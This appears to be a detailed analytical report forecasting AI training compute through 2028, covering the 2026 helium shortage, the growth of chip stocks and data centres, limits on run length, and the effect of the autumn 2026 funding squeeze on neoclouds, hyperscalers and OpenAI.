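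### Helium and gas after the Strait of Hormuz closed

The war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began at the end of February 2026, stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. That cut off about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, nearly all of it from Qatar. Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching, and often nothing else works as well. Helium is also hard to stockpile. *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* (Tom's Hardware) reports that liquid helium must usually reach its buyer within 45 days, and that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply.

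The largest chipmaking countries were badly exposed because they relied heavily on Qatar. South Korea bought about 65% of its imported helium there in 2025. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Taiwan's dependence on Qatar for rare gases at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier.

If helium were a physical limit on chipmaking, a shortage would be expected to reduce chip output, and several analysts did expect trouble. The consultancy GlobalData warned of delayed nodes, slower expansion and more expensive memory in IT-Online's *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks* (2026). Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* predicted less disruption in the first months but noted that South Korea's helium stocks would last only until June.

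Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argued in April that chipmakers would outbid other buyers for helium. Chips account for about 24% of helium use by one estimate, so the two thirds of world supply still available was nearly three times what chipmakers needed. They could also afford higher prices. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, roughly 3% of its revenue, and the company kept more than half its revenue as operating profit. Gas prices in Asia had risen by about 70%, but Epoch AI thought power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten fabs. Dan Hutcheson, the analyst who once expected costs to end Moore's law by 2005, also predicted little effect on chip sales in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026).

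Buyers began bidding up the price of helium almost at once, and by late March spot prices had more than doubled, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times published as *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. The US supplier Airgas told one customer to expect no more than half its usual volume. By July the US had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

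About ten weeks into the war, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found little effect on chipmakers' costs. It attributes this to large inventories, several suppliers and recycling, which lets TSMC recover 80–90% of the helium it uses. The same newsletter had carried Hutcheson's forecast, so this is not an independent check of that forecast. But S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* also reports that chipmakers avoided immediate disruption. It describes a long shortage as the greater risk, in which companies would gradually reserve scarce capacity for their most profitable chips. AI chips would probably get priority.

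Output figures from later in the year also support Epoch AI's forecast. DRAM shipments grew slightly in the third quarter, after South Korea's original helium stocks should have run out. A helium shortage may have limited that growth, but memory makers were already short of factories, which is enough to explain the slow growth. Sales of AI chips also kept rising, although that figure is an average since 2024 and could hide one weak quarter.

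The helium shortage continued. At the end of July, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) still described a threat to advanced chips, and in October the US government classed helium as a critical material (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Iranian strikes had also damaged Qatar's main gas plant, which could take up to five years to repair.

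Outbidding other buyers for helium worked because chipmakers were rich and used only a quarter of the supply. It can secure little more memory for AI data centres, because they already take most of the supply. A forecaster facing a new shortage should therefore start with the share of the input that AI already uses.

### How each factor responds to money

The table shows how each factor of training compute responds to money. "Strong" means a factor changes roughly in proportion to spending, "moderate" means it changes clearly less than that, and "weak" means even large changes in spending have little effect. Cuts and increases have separate columns because they take effect at different speeds. The ratings are judgements, and the times for increases assume that no other input runs short.

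| Factor | Response to money | Time for a cut to take effect | Time for an increase to take effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that one developer rents or buys from existing supply | Strong | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Fair: estimates of company capacity |
| Helium and similar shared inputs | Strong while AI uses a small share | Weeks | Weeks to months | Fair: one episode, in 2026 |
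| Memory taken from other products | Moderate, and shrinking | Months | Months | Fair: prices and shipments in 2026 |
| New fabs, including memory | Strong | Within a year | Three to five years | Good: two slumps and known building times |
| Data centres and their power | Strong where regulators allow it | Days for new orders, months for sites under construction | About two years, longer for some grid connections | Fair: many projects, uncertain totals |
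| Speed per chip, through new nodes | Weak in a short slump, strong over decades | Several years | At least two years | Fair: two slumps and research spending since the 1970s |
| Cost per chip, through experience | Moderate | One to three years | One to three years | Good for wartime goods, poor for AI chips |
| Utilisation | Weak | Months | Months | Poor: figures for only 22 models |
| Length of a training run | Strong up to about nine months | Immediate | Weeks to months | Fair: disclosed run times, few of them recent |
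| Clock speed | Weak | No clear effect | No clear effect since 2004 | Good: two decades of flat speeds |
| Signal delay over long distances | None | Not at all | Not at all | Very good: the speed of light |

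## Building a forecast for ordinary conditions

A forecaster needs a baseline forecast of compute without a shock before estimating the effect of a funding cut or an export ban. The baseline doesn't assume that past growth will continue, because some sources of that growth are running out even without a shock.

### Two methods and their records

One way to build a baseline is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of past training compute and extend it. Another is to forecast each driver separately (budgets, chips and the length of runs) and multiply the results. Both methods have produced bad forecasts.

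In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.6x a year. They made no firm prediction, but argued that nobody should be confident the trend would end soon.

The trend had more or less ended already. Its last data point, AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Had the trend continued, that figure would have grown more than 500-fold by May 2020. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, reports that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. The extended trend was therefore too high by a factor of nearly 300 in under three years, and would have been too high by a factor of nearly 50,000 by the release of Grok 4 in July 2025.

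Part of the problem was the choice of data. The trend line began when researchers trained models on two gaming chips and could scale up quickly by using more of the computers that already existed. It ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run for its time. A rough calculation from the drivers would have shown that the trend could not continue for long. If chips gave 1.4x more computing per dollar each year and runs stayed the same length, budgets had to grow about 8x a year. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost a few million dollars. At 8x a year, $5 million becomes $1 trillion in less than six years.

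CSET made much the same argument in 2022. It expected compute growth to slow because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion among the processors. It said developers almost certainly could not keep up the previous decade's growth, and that the slowdown might already have begun.

CSET was right in the narrow sense that nobody has kept up growth of 11.6x a year. But it also expected researchers to turn away from "brute-force" methods, and it advised governments to invest in talent "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". Instead, training compute rose about 1,800-fold between that 2020 model and Grok 4, or 4.3x a year. Budgets grew, chip sales surged after ChatGPT, and engineers learned to run clusters of more than 100,000 chips. CSET had identified real obstacles but underestimated how much more spending could do to overcome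 them. Its summary gives no growth rate or date for the slowdown, which makes its error impossible to measure exactly.

More recent forecasts have been more accurate, though their errors have had less time to grow. Pilz and colleagues found that leading supercomputers grew 2.5x a year. Extending that rate from the 200,000 chips of xAI's Colossus in March 2025 gives about 680,000 H100-equivalents for July 2026. Epoch AI expected Colossus's successor, Colossus 2, to have 1.1 million by that month, which would make the extrapolation too low by a factor of 1.6.

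Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts training compute by combining projections of investment in the largest cluster, hardware price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys) and the length of training runs. In its median case, training compute grows 4.6x a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative case, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and investment in the largest cluster then levels off at about $30 billion. In the aggressive case, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for a $1 trillion cluster.

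The conservative case already looks too low. By 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had capital costs of about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That figure includes more than hardware, and Anthropic may never use the whole site for one training run, but in the forecast, the industry does not reach that level until 2030.

When Epoch AI added up the electricity that all the training runs in this forecast would need in 2030, the total was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive cases, so Epoch lowered the investment figures. Extending the past trend in compute would not have revealed this problem. Adding up the drivers is therefore the better way to build a baseline beyond a year or two, with the extended trend as a useful check.

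### A model of the stock

Three equations are enough for the baseline and for the shocks applied to it later:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + additions

additions = spending × price-performance

largest run = stock × share given to one run × utilisation × time

The stock can be the world's or one developer's, as long as the share is a fraction of that same stock. If the stock is in H100-equivalents, the last equation also needs to be multiplied by the speed of an H100, about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

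Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies worldwide had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that this stock tripled that year. Additions in 2025 were therefore about 13 million H100-equivalents. The table starts from these figures and assumes that additions keep growing 2.5x a year and that no chips are retired.

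| Year | Additions (H100-equivalents) | Stock at the end of the year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 208 million | 345 million | 2.5x |

The stock grows faster than additions at first because most of the world's AI chips are new. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and in 2025 the stock was still catching up.

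Leaving out retirements causes little error while growth is this fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the documentation for its sales estimates, also leaves them out. At 2.5x growth a year, chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of everything ever sold, so scrapping them all would hardly change the total. If sales stopped growing, old chips would become a larger part of the stock and leaving out retirements would cause a larger error.

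The delay between sale and use matters more now. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips start running three months after they are sold, or about 12 million if they take six months. CoreWeave reported installation times of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year, but chip sellers may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the hardware.

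Price-performance depends on which chips people buy as well as on better technology. Epoch AI rates the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at 2.3 times that of the H100, and Google's TPU v6e at 5.9 times, for the last quarter of 2025. Much of the gap between them is probably Nvidia's profit margin, because the TPU figure reflects what Google pays its supplier. When Google installs more of its own chips, the world gets more computing per dollar without any advance in engineering. This effect has become significant, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

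### Which figures are stocks and which are flows

Published growth rates are often presented as the growth of a stock when they were calculated from a flow. In January 2026 Epoch AI wrote that total available computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, but that rate comes from a trend line fitted to the chips sold each quarter, which is a flow. The newer estimate of 2.5x a year measures the same flow from 2024 onwards, so it leaves out the surge of 2023. By coincidence, 3.3x a year is also the growth rate of the largest single data centre, which is a stock at one site.

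| Measure | Growth per year | Type | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | Flow of chips | Additions |
| World's AI chips, in 2025 | 3x | Stock | Stock |
| Capex of the hyperscalers | 1.7x | Flow of money | Spending |
| Compute spending by Anthropic | 4x | Flow of money, mostly rent | Guide to Anthropic's stock |
| Compute spending by OpenAI | 3x | Flow of money, mostly rent | Guide to OpenAI's stock |
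| OpenAI's computing power, in 2024 and 2025 | 4x | Stock | Stock |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3x | Stock at one site | Check on the largest run |

Hyperscalers buy chips, so their capex pays for additions to the stock. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent, and their rental bills cover every chip they use, including those installed years ago. Their spending therefore follows the size of the stock they use, multiplied by the rental price.

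Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Higher prices explain some of the recent increase. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so fourfold growth in Anthropic's spending may mean less than fourfold growth in its compute. In earlier years, by contrast, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its spending on compute.

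Epoch AI sees some evidence that supply has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, whose sales had not appeared in the company's accounts for the quarter ending July 2026.

The record for the largest site is noisier. When Epoch AI varied the size and opening date of each site within its margins of error, growth ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Its data centre records also cover only about 26% of the world's AI capacity, although it looked for the largest sites first. They show no site clearly larger than Colossus 2 until late 2027, when Google's Goodnight site was due to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October and a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, 3.5 million in November. Meta's Hyperion was due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. A seven-month training run on all of Colossus 2's chips at 40%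 utilisation would use about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Until late 2027, a larger run would need to combine several sites, run for longer or use its chips more efficiently.

The leading developers can't increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates the limit by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach 80% by the end of 2028. Their growth will probably have to slow towards the growth of supply before they reach that share.

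Supply growth may slow as well. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. If efficiency improves 1.28x a year, the 345 million H100-equivalents in the table would need about 180 GW, twice the AI capacity that the International Energy Agency expects the world to add by 2030. They would also be hard to fund. If price-performance rises 1.35x a year, spending must rise 1.85x a year for additions to grow 2.5x a year. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Growing 1.85x a year from there, it would reach about $3.4 trillion in 2028, or roughly 3% of the world economy.

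Funding was still plentiful in the summer of 2026. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Larger companies made the loans safer. Broadcom, which helps to make Google's TPUs, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders without that protection still supplied $4.5 billion, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the binding constraint on AI compute in the near term.

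But the hyperscalers had less room to increase capex than that suggests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, capex can grow faster than operating cash only if the companies borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Even without a shock, a baseline forecast should have their capex growing more slowly than 1.7x a year by 2028.

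### When runs stop getting longer

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a very long run commits the developer to methods and chips that will be out of date by the time it ends.

Suppose a developer wants to finish on a fixed date and has to decide when to start. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work. But a later start would allow better training methods, which Epoch AI estimates improve 3x a year, and better hardware, which improves 1.35x a year. Together they improve about 4.05x a year. With L for the length of the run in years:

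value of the run ∝ L ÷ 4.05^L

best length = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This calculation reproduces Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of progress in methods is uncertain. If methods improved 6x a year, the best length for a training run would be under six months.

By the same formula, 8.6 months is a soft limit on run length. A run half as long has 82% of the value of the best one, and a year-long run has 94%. A developer loses little value by stopping early to release a model sooner, so runs may stop getting longer well before nine months. Developers can also connect new chips during a run, which gives them less reason to wait for better hardware.

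If the longest training runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, they would reach the ceiling in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They would last about seven and a half months at the end of 2026, so extending them further could add only about 15% more compute.

How much growth falls afterwards depends on which of the earlier estimates a forecaster trusts. Dividing the measured growth of 4.17x a year by the 1.53x for training time leaves 2.7x. Multiplying the growth in chip numbers by the growth in speed per chip gives a lower figure, 2.4x, because the fitted rates do not account for all the measured growth. For frontier language models since 2020, growth falls less, from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

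Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but to keep compute growing as before, the number of chips in the largest run would have to grow about 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x. They have enough chips to do this for a while, if they are willing to divert them from experiments or from serving customers.

### Lead times and the trillion-dollar cluster

Large projects also take longer to start. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI's Edelman and Ho argue that developers will scale up in steps, seeing what each larger project earns before deciding on the next, because nobody knows whether a thousandfold jump would pay off. As the steps get larger, each takes longer to show results.

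| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chipmaker upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
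| Have a chipmaker build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They apply this estimate to OpenAI, which they believed had at least $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, with that amount growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

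The five-year delay doesn't follow from the rule in any obvious way:

years without delay = log(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ log 2.2 ≈ 5.3

number of tenfold increases = log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 15) ≈ 1.8

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the lead time at the end is 1.8 years longer than at the start. If that were the whole delay, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2032.

The missing three years come from adding up the delays. Edelman and Ho write that the delays "accumulate", which makes sense if each year's worth of growth has to wait for the results of the one before. The extra wait then rises from zero at the start to 1.8 years at the end, averaging 0.9 years. Over 5.3 years' worth of growth, that adds about 4.9 years and moves the date from late 2030 to 2035.

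The argument depends on whether companies wait for one project to prove itself before they begin the next. If projects overlap, longer lead times delay the whole curve but don't stretch every step. Recent projects seem to overlap. Meta started building Hyperion before its previous giant site, Prometheus, was running. Anthropic's programme uses five data centres that several developers are building at the same time, and its lenders committed before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply in 2026. Assuming that delays fully accumulate therefore seems too pessimistic for the years up to 2026, although it would become more realistic if lenders began to demand results before each new loan.

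Some of the other numbers are also uncertain. The 2.2x growth rate compares OpenAI's yearly spending in mid-2024 and mid-2025, about $6 billion and $13 billion, so the forecast applies the growth rate of a flow, yearly spending, to a stock. Epoch AI's later estimate is that this spending grows 3x a year. At that rate, the trillion-dollar date is spring 2029 without delays, early 2031 with the delay counted once, and late 2032 with full accumulation. Near its end, the essay gives the extra lead time per tenfold increase as eight months instead of a year, and lists four months as plausible. Its example of a slow project was Hyperion, expected in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's later records have Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

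The two methods give similar results over two years. A developer whose compute grows 4x a year would normally grow 16-fold in that time. Counting the delay once reduces that to 5.6-fold, and full accumulation reduces it to 7-fold. Both are close to 2.5x a year. This correction may be too large, because lead times were already getting longer while OpenAI's compute was growing 4x a year, so the trend already includes some of their effect.

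### The largest run by the end of 2028

A run that finishes at the end of 2028 will use the chips its developer has in the middle of that year. This forecast starts with OpenAI because it has disclosed the most. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Outside analysts expected its data centres to reach 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which would be enough for 6–7 million. The forecast uses a central figure of 6 million for that date to allow for some delay.

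After 2026, growth of 2.5x a year is a reasonable central assumption. It is consistent with the correction for lead times. If growth in chip supply slows to 2x a year, the assumed rate would raise OpenAI's share of all AI chips ever sold from about 11% to only 15% by the end of 2028, which other buyers could probably accept.

The share of compute given to one training run is the hardest input to estimate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI uses most of its compute to serve customers and run experiments. The two published estimates for GPT-4.5 imply that training it used between 2% and 7% of the computation OpenAI's chips could have done in 2024. Training Grok 4 used up to a quarter of what xAI's chips could have done in the year before its release, probably because xAI had fewer customers to serve. The central case below assumes one run uses 15% of the chip stock for seven months, or about 9%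 of what the stock could do in a year.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 5 million | 6 million | 7 million |
| Growth per year | 1.8x | 2.5x | 3x |
| Stock in mid-2028 | 12 million | 24 million | 36 million |
| Share given to one run | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Utilisation | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Length of the run | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
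| Largest run (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ |

The central run needs 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion site would just hold that many if it opened on time, and OpenAI would need its partners to build a similar one. Such a site would cost about $100 billion, assuming New Carlisle's cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent falls for two years as price-performance improves. OpenAI's whole fleet would draw about 14 GW in mid-2028. The company forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, so the central case is slightly less ambitious than its plans.

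Extending the trend gives a similar answer once it includes the limit on run length. If compute grows 4.17x a year from Grok 4 until May 2027, and 2.4x to 2.7x a year after that, it reaches about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2028. Without the limit, growth continues at 4.17x a year and compute reaches 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 5x a year throughout, it reaches 1.3 × 10²⁹. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because both use Epoch AI's data and the share given to one run is partly a guess.

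The low and high columns are too far apart to serve as a forecast, because the four terms in the last equation are unlikely to all miss in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the usual method is to square the logarithm of each error, add the squares and take the square root. That gives a range from 9 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But the errors are probably linked, since a developer that raises money easily will have more chips and may also be more willing to use them on one very large run. A range from 7 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP allows for this and seems to have about an 80% chance of containing the true figure. All of these numbers assume 16-bit arithmetic. A run that used 8-bit numbers throughout could perform almost twice as many operations on the same chips.

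## Forecasting after a sudden loss of funding

In the baseline forecast, the largest training run by the end of 2028 uses about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, provided developers and cloud companies can raise the money for their chips. From October 2026, some smaller cloud companies could no longer borrow at rates they could afford. Borrowing problems like these usually take more than a year to affect a training run. A forecaster who knows where the delays are can work out which chips will probably still arrive and which orders are at risk.

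### From a weak quarter to a smaller training run

AI developers rent their chips with revenue and investors' money. When a developer's revenue disappoints, or investors lose confidence for some other reason, share and bond prices fall within days. Lenders then charge more or stop lending. Neoclouds run short of cash first because they depend on new debt. Hyperscalers have other income and can keep spending longer. If they cut capital spending too, chip orders fall, the installed stock grows more slowly, and developers have fewer chips for their largest runs than they had planned.

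| Step | Rough delay | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or sentiment to share and bond prices | Hours to days | None to speak of |
| Prices to lending | Two weeks to two months | Lenders finish deals already under way |
| Lending to neoclouds' orders | One to six months | Cash in hand and customers' prepayments |
| Lending to hyperscalers' capex | Three to twelve months | Other income, signed contracts |
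| Capex to deliveries of chips | Six to twelve months | Orders placed well ahead |
| Deliveries to running chips | One to six months | Installation |
| Running chips to a finished training run | Four to nine months | Length of the run |

These delays are judgements, based partly on the lead times in the baseline. Along the route through the hyperscalers, they total about 15 months to three and a half years. A loss of funding in October 2026 would therefore reduce the largest training runs in early 2028 at the soonest.

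Share prices react fastest. On 4 December 2026, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7% after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, although NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* treats that news as only one of the causes. Chip deliveries change much more slowly. Buyers have already booked nearly all the memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028, according to a Moody's analysis summarised in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026).

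A developer that can't pay the rent on its chips could also lose them within months, long before anyone's capex changes. The chips would still exist, though, and another developer could rent them.

### The squeeze of autumn 2026

In June, Bloomberg reported that volatile technology shares might delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027 (summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026)). On 13 September the company ruled out listing in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) gives safety as the stated reason, so the postponement alone doesn't prove that investors had refused OpenAI money. The postponement still made other investors nervous. SB Energy, a data centre developer that SoftBank controls, postponed its own listing, and the Australian neocloud Firmus withdrew its offering in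 October.

Neoclouds had raised what they could in August and September, and lenders then pulled back. CoreWeave's share price nearly halved between 6 October and mid-November, according to a Barron's article republished by Mint, and a convertible bond it had issued in September was trading at 67 cents on the dollar. Holders can exchange a convertible bond for shares, so that loss reflected the falling share price and not only fear of default. Ordinary data centre bonds fell less. A $1.1 billion bond for a Virginia site leased to CoreWeave lost about 5% in the three weeks after its sale, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Arkady Volozh, chief executive of the neocloud Nebius, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed."

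Insurance against default tells a similar story. By late November a buyer had to pay about 13.14% of the insured amount each year to insure CoreWeave's debt for five years. The figure comes from Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), a market commentary and a weak source, but Reuters also reported that the price had reached a record. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the price implies:

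chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1314 × 5 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 67%

The true expectation is probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

The squeeze had other causes besides AI. Yields on ordinary bonds had reached new highs, which drew investors away from shares, and the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections raised fears of tougher rules on data centre construction. A forecaster therefore can't use the fall in neocloud shares to measure demand for AI.

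The largest companies could still borrow, and did so earlier than they needed to. Oracle said in June that it would issue no more debt in 2026, then in early November sold $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds the day after reporting its September-quarter results, its first offering since 2017.

OpenAI's position also weakened, but less than some headlines suggested. Late-September reports that put its annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion were about $20 billion too high, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), published on 8 October. The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push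 to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprint of that article, attributes the slowdown largely to a weak reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

Revenue therefore stalled at $50 billion rather than falling from $70 billion. NDTV Profit seems to mistake the correction for a loss when it describes the $20 billion as a revenue gap that OpenAI disclosed in October. The stall is still a sharp change, since annualised revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But OpenAI calculates annualised revenue partly by projecting recent usage over a whole year, so the reception of one model can quickly move it in either direction.

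Investors had become more cautious about OpenAI by December. In September it had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide, according to 聯合新聞網's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report. The same summary puts OpenAI's IPO in the first half of 2027.

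Yet in November, while funding was tight, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. (聯合新聞網 reports more than $100 billion.) Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, compared with about $13.5 billion at OpenAI. Investors were still funding AI but choosing companies more carefully. If OpenAI has to give up computing capacity that Anthropic can afford, the largest training run may move from OpenAI to Anthropic without getting smaller.

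### Who can pay without lenders

In their most recent quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). This matched Epoch AI's June projection. Of the five companies, only Microsoft generated enough from its operations to cover its spending.

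Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, shows how quickly the margin shrank. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined total for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, at minus $9.1 billion. The company issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of shares during the quarter (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026).

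The Moody's analysis of the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave allows a rough estimate of what would happen if outside money stopped altogether. Together, these companies generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June and were on course to spend more than $800 billion on capex in 2026. If they could spend only their own cash, capex would fall by about a fifth. Capex would halve only if something else also happened, such as their other business collapsing or their own managers deciding that the chips weren't worth buying.

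Most of the five hyperscalers can also borrow more. Together they had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026, little more than a year's cash flow. But the gap between their capex and cash flow is growing. Moody's thinks capex could pass $1 trillion in 2027. If it did and cash flow stayed at $644 billion, the companies would need more than $350 billion in outside funding that year.

CoreWeave has much less room to borrow. It owes about $47 billion, roughly five times its annualized third-quarter earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Its interest costs that quarter were $846 million, four times its operating income, as Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports. Its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave instead expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits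 within three months, and wants customer payments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its 2027 spending.

Funding a neocloud through customer prepayments could work, because the customers need the chips. But prepayments move the funding problem to the customers' balance sheets, and a neocloud without CoreWeave's $132.5 billion of signed business may not get them. Nebius needs about $250 billion to build its planned 5 GW and had raised only about a fifth of that by September.

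Neoclouds are also a small part of total spending. CoreWeave plans capex of $37–39 billion for 2026, about 5% of what Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta expect to spend. If lenders cut off all neoclouds but no other borrowers, the world's stock of chips would grow slightly more slowly, though developers that were counting on a particular neocloud could be in serious trouble.

OpenAI also depends on outside money. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, which would let it keep spending for a while without new funding. But in a July presentation it projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, more than twice that balance. Some of that outflow has already happened.

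### Announced, contracted and spent money

Estimates of OpenAI's spending plans have changed by hundreds of billions of dollars within a year, and the figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Amount | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments that OpenAI's chief executive announced |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for spending on compute by 2030 |
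| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Projected spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing commitments that OpenAI has signed up for by the end of the decade |

Futurism described the February target as a massive downshift. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spread the $1.4 trillion over about eight years, so a shorter period may explain part of the drop. The later increase is also uncertain. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the July category includes infrastructure and may be broader than the February one.

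All these sums are far larger than what OpenAI has spent. In 2025 it took in $13.1 billion and used up another $8 billion of cash, so it spent roughly $21 billion in total, or 1.5% of $1.4 trillion. Its plans also depend on future revenue, which the July presentation shows rising from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or nearly 1.8x a year. Two months of flat revenue don't rule out that growth, but a flat year probably would.

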